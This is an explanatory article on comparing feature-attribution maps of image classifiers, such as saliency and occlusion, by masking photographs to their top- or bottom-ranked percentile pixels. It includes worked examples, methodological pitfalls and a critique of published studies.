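# Comparing feature-attribution maps by masking images to their top and bottom percentile pixels

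## Attribution maps and why they are hard to compare directly

An attribution map gives each pixel in an image a number, with higher numbers for pixels that mattered more to an image classifier's decision. Researchers use these maps to find out what a neural network relies on, such as whether it labels a photograph "dog" because of the animal or the snow behind it. There are many methods for making the maps, and two methods applied to the same network and photograph often produce visibly different ones.

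Percentile masking is one way to compare attribution maps. A researcher ranks an image's pixels by their scores in each map, keeps only those above or only those below a chosen cutoff, and checks what a network or a person can still recognise. The resulting pictures are called explanation-masked images.

An attribution map describes a classifier's decision as measured by a class score. A classifier with C categories computes C scores for an image, one per category, and the highest score determines the label. These scores are the network's raw outputs, before softmax rescales them into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of "dog" can fall just because the score for "cat" has risen, but the raw score for "dog" doesn't depend on the score for "cat". S(x) denotes the raw score of an image x for one class.

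*Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, defines the output of every attribution method as a relevance score for each input feature with respect to one output of the network. A map is therefore specific to one image, one class and one network. But "relevance" has no agreed unit or definition. Each method computes its own quantity as the score, which causes most of the difficulty in comparing maps.

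### Saliency and occlusion

Many writers, Molnar included, call any attribution map a saliency map. In the narrower sense saliency is one particular method, which *Saliency Maps* credits to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman and calls Vanilla Gradient. It takes one forward pass through the network, to get the class score, and one backward pass, to get the derivative of that score with respect to every input value. The saliency of pixel i is the size of its derivative:

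Rᵢ = |∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ|

The justification is a first-order Taylor expansion. The class score is a highly non-linear function of the image, but it is approximately linear very close to a given image, S(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, where w is the gradient at that image. If pixel i changes by a small amount δ, the score changes by about wᵢδ. Taking the absolute value of wᵢ discards its sign, so a pixel that would lower the score if brightened ranks as high as one that would raise it by the same amount.

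Occlusion involves no derivatives. Al-Ghetaa (2024), in *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Explainability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, describes the procedure: slide a patch across the image, run the network again at each position, and record how far the class score falls. With M as a mask that equals 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, the occlusion score of that region is

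R(M) = S(x) − S(x · (1 − M))

In this version, the patch sets the pixels it covers to zero. A large positive value means that the network relied on something in the region, and a negative value means that the score rose when the patch covered it.

So saliency measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, and occlusion the effect of taking a region away. These can come apart completely. *Saliency Maps* takes an example from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje in which two inputs, a and b, feed an output that rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. One way to write it is

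y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

When a = 2 and b = 0, the output is 1. Changing either input slightly leaves it at 1, so both gradients are zero and a saliency map would show nothing. Setting a to zero, however, drops the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives a the largest possible score even though its gradient is zero.

Occlusion can also miss inputs that matter, as the same function shows. When a = 1 and b = 1, covering either one alone leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough. The output drops to zero only when the patch is large enough to hide both. A pixel's occlusion score therefore depends on the size of the patch and on what else it covers. If a network can recognise a dog from either its head or its legs, a patch that hides just one of them may lower the dog score only slightly.

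Occlusion is also slower than saliency because it needs a separate run of the network for every position of the patch. However, it uses only the network's outputs, while saliency requires access to the internals.

Four other methods recur in the literature on masked images, all of them relatives of saliency:

- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times over, computes a saliency map for each noisy copy and averages the maps, which evens out the fast fluctuations of the raw gradient.
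- Deconvolution runs the network's operations in reverse, from the output back to the pixels, and at each ReLU (the unit that turns negative activations into zero) lets only positive backward signals through.
- Guided backpropagation is an ordinary backward pass that also discards every negative gradient on its way down.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image, and multiplies the total for each pixel by the difference between its real and its baseline value.

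Each of these rules can change the map. In the worked example in *Saliency Maps*, a unit has an activation of zero on the forward pass and receives a gradient of 1.1 on the backward pass. The saliency method blocks that gradient because the unit was inactive, while deconvolution passes it on in full. A deep network contains many such units.

### How far the methods disagree

Molnar compares attribution maps for a photograph of a dog sitting beside a book. VGG-16, a convolutional network, labelled the picture "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Saliency and SmoothGrad both highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, a coarser method that works from the last convolutional layer, highlighted only the book. The book may have contributed to the label, but nobody has an independent record of what the network used, so we can't tell whether the Grad-CAM map is wrong. Molnar regards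 this lack of ground truth as the big issue with all of these methods.

Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) tested the disagreement statistically in *MAPS* (Masked Attribution-based Probing of Strategies), the most developed work on explanation-masked images so far. They computed maps for 200 test photographs of ten kinds of object, using eleven network architectures and twelve attribution methods, including SmoothGrad, which they call Noise Tunnel Saliency. They then compared two distances between maps of the same photograph: the distance between maps from different methods on a single trained network, and the distance between maps from a single method on independently trained copies of a network.

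They z-scored each map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a method that produces large numbers would look distant from all the others. They then took the L2 distance between maps, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding entries. For two z-scored maps with n entries each, the squared L2 distance is 2n(1 − r), where r is their Pearson correlation, so the test in effect compares correlations.

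Maps varied more between methods than between copies of the network (one-tailed Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p < 0.001). Muzellec and colleagues report the test statistic as Z = 0, but a true Z of zero would give a p-value of one half. The figure is presumably the rank sum that the same test produces, and a rank sum of zero would mean that the difference ran in the same direction on every image. This suggests that the difference is consistent, but they don't report how large it is.

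The distance between copies may also be an unreliable yardstick. Muzellec and colleagues started from networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained only the final classification layer, keeping every other layer frozen. They do not specify in their methods how much the "independently trained" copies differ. If the copies share all their frozen layers, gradients pass back through almost identical layers in each copy, and the maps have little room to vary. Some methods may also respond weakly to the network itself. *Saliency Maps* reports that guided backpropagation failed a test by Adebayo and colleagues of whether maps depend on the model and its training data. Either effect would shrink the distance between copies and make the comparison look more favourable than it should.

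The disagreement between methods on the same network does not depend on that measure. A single map reflects the choice of method to an unknown degree, so it cannot be read simply as the network's strategy.

### Obstacles to subtracting one map from another

Al-Ghetaa measured how far apart pairs of maps are, such as a saliency map and an occlusion map of the same dog. He compared ten methods on ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, again using 200 photographs. He used numerical distances such as L2 and a perceptual one, LPIPS, which compares pictures through the features that a neural network extracts from them. Neither kind was precise enough, because distances were unexpectedly high between maps that, to a human eye, highlighted the same areas.

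He attributes this mainly to two causes. One is that each method has its own numeric range. One method's values might run from −1 to 1 and another's from 0 to 250. The units underlying these ranges also differ. Occlusion scores are differences in class score, while saliency scores are changes in class score per unit of pixel intensity. If an engineer stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and adjusts the network to match, every saliency score shrinks by a factor of 255 but the occlusion scores don't change. Subtracting one map from the other therefore doesn't give a meaningful result.

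Al-Ghetaa's first correction was to rescale all maps to the range from 0 to 1. This helps, but each map's scale then depends only on its lowest and highest values, so a single unusually high pixel pushes the rest of the map towards zero.

Rescaling does not remove the other cause. Gradient methods assign a value to every pixel, even if it is very small for unimportant ones, and a distance such as L2 adds up the differences across all of them. For example, suppose that two rescaled maps cover an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Muzellec and colleagues fed to their networks, which makes 50,176 pixels in total. The maps differ by 0.2 on each of the top 5% of pixels, which is a real disagreement about what matters, and by 0.05 on each of the remaining 95%. The top pixels contribute about 100 to the squared distance and the background contributes about 119, so more than half of the squared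 distance comes from pixels that both methods rate as unimportant.

Z-scoring does not remove this problem either. Two maps can rank all the pixels identically and still correlate poorly if one has a few sharp peaks and the other declines gently.

Al-Ghetaa's remedy was to use each map only to rank the pixels. A percentile cutoff divides the ranking, and the masked image shows the photograph's original pixels at the selected positions. Multiplying a map by 250, or applying any other transformation that preserves order, leaves the ranking unchanged, so the maps' numeric ranges no longer matter. Faint background values no longer add up, because each pixel is either shown or masked. Display conventions don't matter either. One method's heat map may mark important pixels in red and another's in blue, but where both methods select the same pixel, both masked images show its original value.

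Masking by percentile discards all information about magnitude. A map in which one small region scores far higher than everything else can produce the same masked image as a map in which thousands of pixels nearly tie. Pixels with almost equal scores also end up on opposite sides of the cutoff.

In exchange, masking produces images that researchers can show to the network that supplied the map, to a different network or to a person. Measuring the distance between heat maps doesn't allow this. Nobody can compute the gradient of a human observer's decision with respect to a pixel, but researchers can easily measure how well both people and networks recognize masked photographs, which drew vision scientists to the technique.

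### Origin of explanation-masked images

The term appears in *Evaluating the Alignment of Machine and Human Explanations in Visual Object Recognition* (Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar, 2024), a poster abstract for the May 2024 meeting of the Vision Sciences Society. Yousif Kashef Alghetaa (spelled Al-Ghetaa in the thesis) and Kohitij Kar worked at York University, and Simon Kornblith at the AI company Anthropic. They used ResNet-50's attribution maps to mask images, then tested the masked images on ResNet-50 and on AlexNet, an older network that stood in for a human observer.

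The same three researchers, Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar, presented a longer abstract in 2024 at CCN, a computational neuroscience conference, titled *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Interpretability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*. They distinguish the positive masked image, which keeps the top-ranked pixels, from the negative masked image, which keeps the rest. They credit the filtering of images by attribution rank to a 2019 benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, which removes highly ranked pixels and retrains the network. Alghetaa's thesis followed in August 2024 and describes the procedure more fully.

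In the MAPS preprint of October 2025, Sabine Muzellec and colleagues developed the use of masked images into a general method for comparing networks, people and monkeys. The paper does not appear to have been published in a journal by early October 2026. A May 2026 copy of Muzellec's website listed it as under revision at *Communications Psychology*.

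## Building the positive and negative masked images

Alghetaa and colleagues make masked images in two steps: they compute an attribution map, then separate the pixels at the percentile cutoff. Anyone who builds the images has to make several more decisions along the way. The full procedure is:

1. Choose a network, an image x and a class, and compute an attribution map.
2. Reduce the map to a single score rᵢ for each pixel i.
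3. Choose a percentile q and find the cutoff t, the score that q% of the pixels do not exceed.
4. Make a binary mask M, where Mᵢ is 1 if rᵢ > t and 0 otherwise.
5. Choose a fill f, an image of the same size that supplies the values for removed pixels.
6. Combine the image and the fill.

The positive masked image x⁺ and the negative masked image x⁻ are then

x⁺ = M · x + (1 − M) · f

x⁻ = (1 − M) · x + M · f

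where each multiplication works pixel by pixel. With a grey fill, f is 0.5 everywhere on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

Adding the two formulas gives x⁺ + x⁻ = x + f, so every original pixel appears in exactly one of the two images. The split is usually very uneven, and is equal only at the 50th percentile. At the 95th percentile, the positive image shows 5% of the photograph and the negative image shows 95%, or about 2,500 and 47,700 pixels of a 224 by 224 image.

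The negative image keeps 19 times as many pixels as the positive image, so a network may do better on it for that reason alone. Comparing the best-ranked and worst-ranked pixels at equal area requires a third image that keeps only the bottom 5% and fills the rest. Its mask uses a separate cutoff at the 5th percentile and equals 1 for pixels at or below it.

### An eight-pixel example

Suppose that an image has eight grey-scale pixels and that the class score is a weighted sum of their brightness values. The fill is grey, 0.5. Replacing pixel i with grey then lowers the score by

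cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5)

where wᵢ is the pixel's weight. This is the pixel's contribution relative to grey, and it is also its occlusion score if the patch is grey and covers one pixel at a time. The saliency score is the absolute value of the weight, because the gradient of a weighted sum is just its weights.

| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Saliency score | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
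| 2 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.3 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to 3.15, so the full image scores 3.15 more than an all-grey one. A cutoff at the 75th percentile selects the top two pixels under each method. For saliency, these are pixels 1 and 2, so the positive masked image scores 1.2 above grey and the negative masked image scores 1.95 above grey. For occlusion, they are pixels 2 and 3, and the corresponding scores are 2.2 and 0.95.

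The methods differ because saliency doesn't account for how bright the pixels are. Pixel 1 has the largest weight, so a small change to it would move the score more than the same change to any other pixel. But it has the same brightness as the grey fill, so showing it doesn't change the score. Pixel 3 has a negative weight, so the score rises as the pixel gets darker. Showing it raises the class score because it is much darker than the fill, but saliency ranks it third and leaves it out.

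Saliency's negative image scores higher than its positive image, but it shows six pixels while the positive image shows only two, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that saliency ranked the pixels the wrong way round. An image showing only the bottom two pixels under saliency, 7 and 8, scores 0.05 above grey, compared with 1.2 for the top two.

Occlusion's advantage here comes from how the example is set up. The score is a sum, and the occlusion patch is the same grey as the fill, so each pixel's occlusion score equals what it adds to the masked image's score. No other ranking can give a higher-scoring positive image of the same size. The scores of the positive and negative images add up to 3.15 only because the model is linear. In a real network, pixels interact, so neither result is guaranteed.

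Occlusion's positive image leads saliency's by 1.2 with one pixel visible, 1.0 with two, 0.8 with three and 0.4 with four. The lead shrinks because the two selections increasingly overlap.

### Reducing the map to one score per pixel

Some attribution methods produce negative scores, and the researcher must decide how to handle them. Muzellec and colleagues take absolute values to capture the overall strength of each pixel's contribution, so strong evidence against the class can end up in the positive masked image. For example, if a photograph shows a dog with a cat in the corner, and covering the cat raises the dog score, the cat's pixels have negative occlusion scores. Taking absolute values may place them among the top pixels.

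In the eight-pixel example, the choice between signed and absolute occlusion scores makes no difference at a budget of two pixels, but it does at five. Ranking by signed score selects pixels 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and the positive image scores 3.45 above grey. That is more than the full image scores, because the positive image leaves out pixel 6, the only one that counts against the class. Ranking by absolute score selects pixel 6 instead of pixel 8, and the positive image scores 3.1.

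Keeping the sign makes sense for occlusion if the question is which pixels support the label. It makes less sense for gradients, because the sign of a gradient indicates whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score, not whether the pixel's current value helps the class. Pixel 3 is the second most helpful pixel in the image, but its gradient is negative, and a signed gradient ranking would put it last.

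Al-Ghetaa rescales each map to the range from 0 to 1. Unlike taking absolute values, this turns the most negative score into 0 and keeps the pixels in the same order, so in a map with signed scores the strongest evidence against the class would go into the negative masked image.

A gradient saliency map of a colour image has three scores per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The researcher has to combine them into one score, and the order of operations matters. If the gradient at a pixel is +3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue, taking absolute values and then averaging gives 2, while averaging first gives 0. Occlusion usually doesn't require this step, because the patch covers all three channels together.

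The signed average measures the effect of brightening all three channels together, so it misses a network's sensitivity to colour changes, such as a shift from green to red. *Attritbuion [sic] Methods for Image Classification Models*, an open-source code library, averages the channels before taking absolute values. A pixel whose colour matters greatly to the network could therefore be missing from its masks.

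Muzellec and colleagues take absolute values, then rescale each channel separately to the range from 0 to 1 and select the top share of pixels "across channels". Rescaling the channels separately can change the ranking, which rescaling the whole map would not do. If the red scores run from 0 to 10 and the blue scores from 0 to 1, a red score of 8 becomes 0.8 and ranks below a blue score of 0.9. Scores in a channel that the network barely uses can therefore move far up the ranking.

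The paper does not specify whether the three colour channels share one mask. If each channel had its own, a pixel could keep its red value while its green and blue values were replaced with grey, creating colours that are not in the photograph. If 5% of the colour values were kept, they could also be spread over as many as 15% of the pixels. Anyone repeating the study would need to settle this, because people and networks may respond differently to a few intact pixels than to many discoloured ones.

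### Setting the cutoff

A researcher can compute a separate cutoff for each image or pool the scores of many images and use one cutoff for all. With separate cutoffs, every positive image shows the same share of its photograph. Muzellec and colleagues appear to use separate cutoffs, since they write that an image at 5% retains only the top 5% of pixels. Al-Ghetaa appears to pool the scores, because he describes aggregating all the maps from one method to get percentile ranks for the pixels.

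Pooling pixels across images to set the cutoff lets the visible area vary from image to image. Suppose a pooled cutoff keeps 5% of all the pixels in two photographs of equal size. If those pixels are all in one photograph, its positive image shows 10% of its pixels, and the other photograph's positive image is entirely fill. Rescaling each map to 0–1 beforehand does not prevent this, because a map with one sharp peak then has low values almost everywhere else, and few of its pixels exceed the pooled cutoff.

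*Feature Accentuation* (2024) argues for pooling values across images when scaling heat maps for a related technique, which exaggerates whatever a chosen unit of a network responds to in an image. When researchers scale each heat map by its own values, an image full of bananas and an image with hardly any trace of them can end up with similar maps for "banana". Scaling across many images allows a map to be bright everywhere or nowhere. A percentile cutoff for each image has the same weakness as scaling each map separately, because it always selects a top 5%, even in a photograph where nothing mattered much.

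Separate cutoffs are still the better choice for comparing attribution methods, because recognition depends partly on how much of a photograph is visible. If one method's mask shows 10% of an image and another's shows 2%, the difference in area alone could explain a difference in accuracy.

Researchers can also take the size of the scores into account in other ways. The same code library has a second set of masking routines that place the cutoff at a fraction of the highest score instead of at a percentile. The number of visible pixels then depends on how the scores are distributed, and a single outlier can leave almost everything hidden. These routines use the highest score in the whole batch of images, so the mask for one image depends on which others are in the batch. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) includes tests that multiply the image by the map, which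 scales each pixel by its score. This preserves differences in magnitude but changes the pixels' colours. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* proposes keeping the order-based masking and scoring a map on how well the sizes of its values match the model's response.

#### Ties and zeros

The formula for the mask assumes that few pixels have exactly the same score. Occlusion often violates this assumption because it gives every pixel under a patch the same score. Non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels divide a 224 by 224 image into 196 regions, each covering about 0.51% of the image. With a budget of 1%, the cutoff falls inside the second-ranked region, so keeping only the pixels strictly above the cutoff leaves one region, about half of the intended budget. At 5%, the same rule keeps nine regions, or 4.6% of the image. Overlapping patches produce finer differences in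 score and reduce the problem.

Zeros can cause a larger error in how much of the image is shown. Suppose 60% of the scores in a map are zero and the rest are positive. A budget of 50% then puts the cutoff at zero. Keeping only the pixels above the cutoff shows 40% of the image, while keeping those at or above it shows the whole image.

Even a single tie can affect the result. In the example, pixels 5 and 6 both have a saliency score of 1 and tie for fifth place. The five-pixel positive image scores 3.4 above grey if it includes pixel 5 and 2.7 if it includes pixel 6. A sorting program may break ties by position in the array, which would favour one side of the photograph. It is safer to select an exact number of pixels, break ties at random and record how much of the image is visible.

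#### The series of cutoffs

No single cutoff can be known in advance to be right. Al-Ghetaa considers the choice speculative and samples a range, using 15 thresholds to compare attribution methods. Muzellec and colleagues use 12, which keep 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 50% of the pixels. Four of these keep 5% or less, so the mask has to exclude most of any object that isn't very small.

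With one cutoff per image and a consistent rule for ties, the images in such a series are nested, so the top 10% of pixels includes the top 5%. If a network recognises a dog at 10% but not at 5%, adding the pixels ranked between the two enabled recognition, given that the higher-ranked ones were already visible. For 200 photographs, twelve attribution methods and twelve cutoffs, each network's maps produce 28,800 positive masked images. Networks can process that many, but it is far too many for human observers, and Muzellec and colleagues used only six cutoffs in their main human experiment.

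Cutoff labels often cause errors. A 95th percentile cutoff keeps the top 5% of pixels, but "95%" or "5%" alone could mean the share kept or the share removed. Al-Ghetaa describes retaining "the top percentiles (50, 60, 90, etc.)". That might mean keeping 50, 60 and 90% of the pixels, or cutting at the 50th, 60th and 90th percentiles, which keeps 50, 40 and 10%. His example of the 95th percentile, which separates the top 5%, favours the second reading.

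Muzellec and colleagues also switch between reporting the share of pixels kept and the share removed. Their twelve cutoffs give the share kept, but the 90.88% they report for images that show only the object is presumably the share removed, because they describe these images as having very few pixels. About 9% would then be visible. They also give people's accuracy at an "80% pixel budget", although the experiment tested budgets from 5 to 50%. Those images probably showed 20% of the pixels, which was one of the budgets tested. Reading these two figures as the share kept would reverse the conclusion about how much of a photograph people need.

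### Choosing the fill

Muzellec and colleagues replace the removed pixels with a uniform grey. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* sets them to zero, and one routine in the code library replaces them with a heavily blurred version of the image. Al-Ghetaa also tried a phase-scrambled background, which has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as a photograph but no recognisable shapes. Every fill adds something to the image that can itself change a network's output.

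The fill also affects which attribution method appears to do better. If the fill in the eight-pixel example is black instead of grey, each pixel contributes its weight times its full brightness, and the full image scores 7.9 above an all-black one. Saliency's top two pixels, 1 and 2, score 4.7, while the pair that occlusion chose with a grey patch, 2 and 3, scores 2.45. Occlusion therefore trails saliency by 2.25, although it led by 1.0 with the grey fill and neither map has changed.

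This happens because the occlusion map used a grey patch and the masked image used a black fill. With a black patch, occlusion would also choose pixels 1 and 2. Occlusion measures the effect of replacing a region with one particular value, so it is fairest to use that value in the masked images too. Al-Ghetaa's occlusion formula sets covered pixels to zero, but the colour zero represents depends on how the images are prepared. In an unprocessed image, zero is black. Muzellec and colleagues subtract ImageNet's average colour from each photograph before passing it to a network, so zero represents that average colour instead.

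The edges of the visible regions can also differ. A binary mask switches abruptly between photograph and fill. Muzellec and colleagues compare their masked images with others based on Bubbles, an older method that shows people random patches of a picture to work out which ones help. For the Bubbles images, they blur the importance maps and soften the edges of the visible regions. The two kinds of image therefore differ in texture as well as in which parts of the photograph they show, and people may find smooth patches easier to recognise than scattered pixels with hard edges.

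### Other meanings of "positive" and "negative"

In explanation-masked images, "positive" and "negative" refer to a pixel's rank, so a negative masked image can include pixels that moderately support the class. In the example, occlusion selects pixels 2 and 3, and the negative masked image shows the other six. Three of these have positive scores, two have a score of zero, and only pixel 6 has a negative score.

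Other work uses "positive" and "negative" to refer to the sign of the score. The code library *Attribution Methods for Image Classification Models* has "keep positive" masks, which rank only the pixels with scores above zero, and "keep negative" masks, which rank only those below zero. Both masks hide pixels that score exactly zero, and either may show fewer pixels than its budget allows. With a budget of four pixels and the occlusion scores from the example, a keep-negative mask shows only pixel 6. Together, the two masks may leave much of the photograph hidden.

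The terms "positive perturbation" and "negative perturbation" have yet another meaning, the order in which pixels are removed. In *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, positive perturbation blacks out pixels from the highest-ranked down, and negative perturbation from the lowest-ranked up, 10% at a time. Positive perturbation therefore produces a series of negative masked images, and negative perturbation a series of positive ones, the reverse of what the names suggest to a reader used to masked images.

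The table shows what each term means for a step of 10%, assuming that there are no ties.

| Term | Pixels that stay visible |
|---|---|
| Positive masked image, 90th percentile | Top 10% by rank |
| Negative masked image, 90th percentile | Bottom 90% by rank |
| Keep-positive mask, 10% budget | The highest scores above zero, up to 10% of the image |
| Keep-negative mask, 10% budget | The lowest scores below zero, up to 10% of the image |
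| Positive perturbation, 10% removed | Bottom 90% by rank |
| Negative perturbation, 10% removed | Top 90% by rank |

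## Comparing saliency and occlusion through the pixels they keep

If two masked images use the same photograph, pixel budget and fill, they can differ only in which pixels the attribution maps ranked highest. At a budget of 5%, the positive masked image of a 224 by 224 photograph shows about 2,509 pixels. Saliency keeps mostly single points and thin broken lines, spread over the object and often the background. Occlusion with non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels keeps about ten square blocks, each an intact piece of the photograph.

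### Scattered points and whole blocks

Saliency computes a separate derivative for every pixel and does not constrain neighbouring pixels to have similar scores. Edges and textures tend to score higher because they activate many of the network's early units, and only active units pass a gradient back.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele measured how widely such scores spread. They placed four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, chose one of the classes, and calculated what share of a map's positive score fell on the photograph of that class. A uniform map would get 25%. At the level of input pixels, the gradient methods did poorly, with positive scores nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it.

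The scattered points in a saliency mask may look like noise but still mark pixels that affect the class score, at least when their values change slightly. In another test, Rao and colleagues cut the connections between each class score and the other photographs in the grid, so that those photographs could not affect that score. The gradient methods then gave the disconnected photographs no attribution, and occlusion also did well.

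Each occlusion block is either fully visible or fully hidden, so a visible block at the edge of a dog's ear also shows the snow behind it. The grid's position also matters. If the dog's eye falls on the line between two blocks, each patch hides only half of it, and neither block may reach the top ten. Moving the grid by eight pixels could make the eye visible.

#### Patch size and stride

The stride is the distance the patch moves between consecutive runs of the network. If the stride is smaller than the patch, the patches overlap, and each pixel can take the average score of all the patches that cover it. The table shows the effect on a 224 by 224 image. The number of runs excludes the run on the intact image.

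| Patch | Stride | Network runs | Smallest unit of the map | Units in a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 32 | 49 | 32 × 32 pixels | 2.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 196 | 16 × 16 pixels | 9.8 |
| 16 × 16 | 8 | 729 | 8 × 8 pixels | 39.2 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 784 | 8 × 8 pixels | 39.2 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 43,681 | 1 pixel | 2,509 |

Rao and colleagues used patches of 16 by 16 pixels with a stride of 8, which gives units of the same size as non-overlapping 8 by 8 patches. With overlap, however, each unit away from the border averages four patch scores and shares two of those patches with the unit next to it. Neighbouring units therefore get similar scores, and the visible area forms a few connected regions. Non-overlapping patches share no scores with their neighbours, so the 39 visible blocks can lie further apart.

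Occlusion is more like a gradient method when the patch is very small. If the patch sets a single pixel to zero, and the network is close to linear over that change, the class score falls by approximately the pixel's value times its gradient, xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ. This is the formula for the input × gradient method. Some of the visual contrast between saliency and occlusion therefore comes from the patch size, which the researcher chooses. Al-Ghetaa describes the sliding patch but not its size or stride, so nobody can reproduce his occlusion masks from the thesis alone.

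#### Smoothing

A researcher can also make a gradient map less scattered by averaging each score with those around it. Rao and colleagues smoothed maps from integrated gradients and input × gradient with a Gaussian kernel, which gives nearby pixels the most weight. Their kernels were up to 257 pixels wide, on grids of photographs measuring 448 by 448 pixels. On VGG11, a convolutional network, positive scores gathered on the correct photograph and negative scores elsewhere, and wider kernels worked better.

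Smoothing also made integrated gradients and Grad-CAM more likely to locate the class well on the same photographs. On VGG11, the rank correlation between their performance on each photograph rose from 0.34 to 0.80. The benefit of smoothing depended on the network, however. On ResNet18, it helped integrated gradients but not input × gradient. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which re-centres the signals inside a network and so changes which contributions count as positive. When they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, smoothing no longer systematically improved input × gradient.

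They did not smooth plain saliency maps, and the result may not carry over, because saliency discards the signs that allowed positive and negative scores to separate. The order of averaging and taking absolute values would matter, as it does when combining colour channels. Suppose that four neighbouring pixels have gradients of +3, −3, +3 and −3, and four others all have +1. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 3 for the first group and 1 for the second. Averaging first gives 0 and 1, which reverses the ranking. Taking absolute values first favours areas where the network is sensitive to fine texture, while averaging first favours areas where it responds to overall brightness.

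SmoothGrad, despite its name, steadies each pixel's score separately and does not directly force neighbours to agree.

Some researchers build smoothness into the mask. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) trained one network to produce masks and another to classify the masked images. The training objective penalised differences between neighbouring mask values. When they removed this penalty, the masks for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, filled with fine-grained noise, and the insertion score fell from 61.06 to 58.88. The insertion score summarises how quickly the predicted class's probability rises as pixels appear in order of importance.

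Formby and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the penalty also improved predictive performance. Accuracy on masked images was 67.33% without the penalty and 67.19% with it. This difference is too small to mean much, since they report the full model's accuracy as 67.04% in one place and 67.19% in another. A classifier trained alongside its masks seems to handle scattered masks about as well as smooth ones, but an ordinary classifier or a person has not had that training.

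### Legibility at the same pixel budget

Two images with the same number of visible pixels can differ greatly in how much a viewer can recognise. An edge or a texture is a difference between adjacent pixels, so a lone pixel surrounded by grey shows only a colour. A 16 by 16 block contains 480 pairs of adjacent pixels, so ten blocks contain 4,800. Placing 2,509 pixels at random in the image would leave only about 250 adjacent pairs visible. Saliency's points follow edges to some extent, so the number of visible pairs in a saliency mask is probably between these two figures.

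Blocks are not always easier to recognise, though. Points spread over a whole object can trace its outline, while ten blocks may all show the same stretch of fur. Al-Ghetaa prints a photograph of a person masked by two methods on VGG-16, and judges that SmoothGrad kept the features people need while occlusion kept fewer of them. This is a single example and uses SmoothGrad instead of plain saliency, but it goes against the expectation that blocks are easier to recognise.

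If a viewer recognises more photographs under one method, that method may have found more important pixels, or it may just have kept pixels in a more readable arrangement. A researcher can separate these explanations by comparing both maps at the same resolution. For example, they can average the saliency scores within each of the 196 blocks used for occlusion, then keep the ten highest-scoring blocks under each method. Both masked images then consist of whole blocks and differ only in where those blocks are.

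### The Sharpness score

Al-Ghetaa compared masked images numerically with a score that he calls Sharpness. It has nothing to do with how crisp an image looks. It measures whether two methods' outputs for one photograph are closer together than their outputs for different photographs. For methods A and B and N photographs,

Sharpness = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ d(Eᵢᴬ, Eᵢᴮ) < (1/(N − 1)) Σ(j≠i) d(Eᵢᴬ, Eⱼᴮ) ]

Here Eᵢᴬ is method A's output for photograph i, which can be a raw map or a masked image, and d is a distance. The bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Sharpness is therefore the share of photographs for which A's output is closer to B's output on the same photograph than it is, on average, to B's outputs on the others.

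Al-Ghetaa scored each of the 45 pairs of the ten methods with six measures, which gives 270 Sharpness scores for the raw maps and another 270 at each of his 15 cutoffs. The ResNet-50 maps covered 200 photographs from COCO, a public image collection, so each score is computed from a 200-by-200 table of distances.

Five of the measures are what he calls statistical:

- L1, the sum of the absolute differences between pixels
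- L2
- RMSE, the square root of the average squared difference
- PSNR, a logarithmic version of RMSE
- SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows

The sixth is the perceptual measure LPIPS. The six measures are not independent tests. RMSE is L2 divided by a constant, so the two must give identical Sharpness scores, and PSNR's scores will usually be close to theirs.

Mean Sharpness was 0.679 ± 0.181 for the raw maps and 0.986 ± 0.018 for positive masked images at the 50th percentile. Sharpness then fell as the cutoff rose to the 80th percentile, and increased again beyond it. The statistical measures scored higher than LPIPS at the lower cutoffs but lower at the highest ones. These are averages over many pairs of methods, and Al-Ghetaa does not discuss a separate result for saliency and occlusion.

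The thesis defines its measure in two inconsistent ways, which affects how impressive 0.679 is. Under the formula, a photograph passes if its same-photograph distance is below the average of the other distances. In the prose, Al-Ghetaa describes a distance lower than all the others, which is much harder to achieve. For example, if the same-photograph distance is 9 and the other 199 distances consist of 100 eights and 99 twelves, their average is about 10. The photograph passes under the formula even though more than half of the others are closer. If the two methods had nothing in common, about half of all photographs would pass by chance under the formula, but only one in 200 would pass under the stricter rule. If he used the formula, the raw maps scored only moderately above chance.

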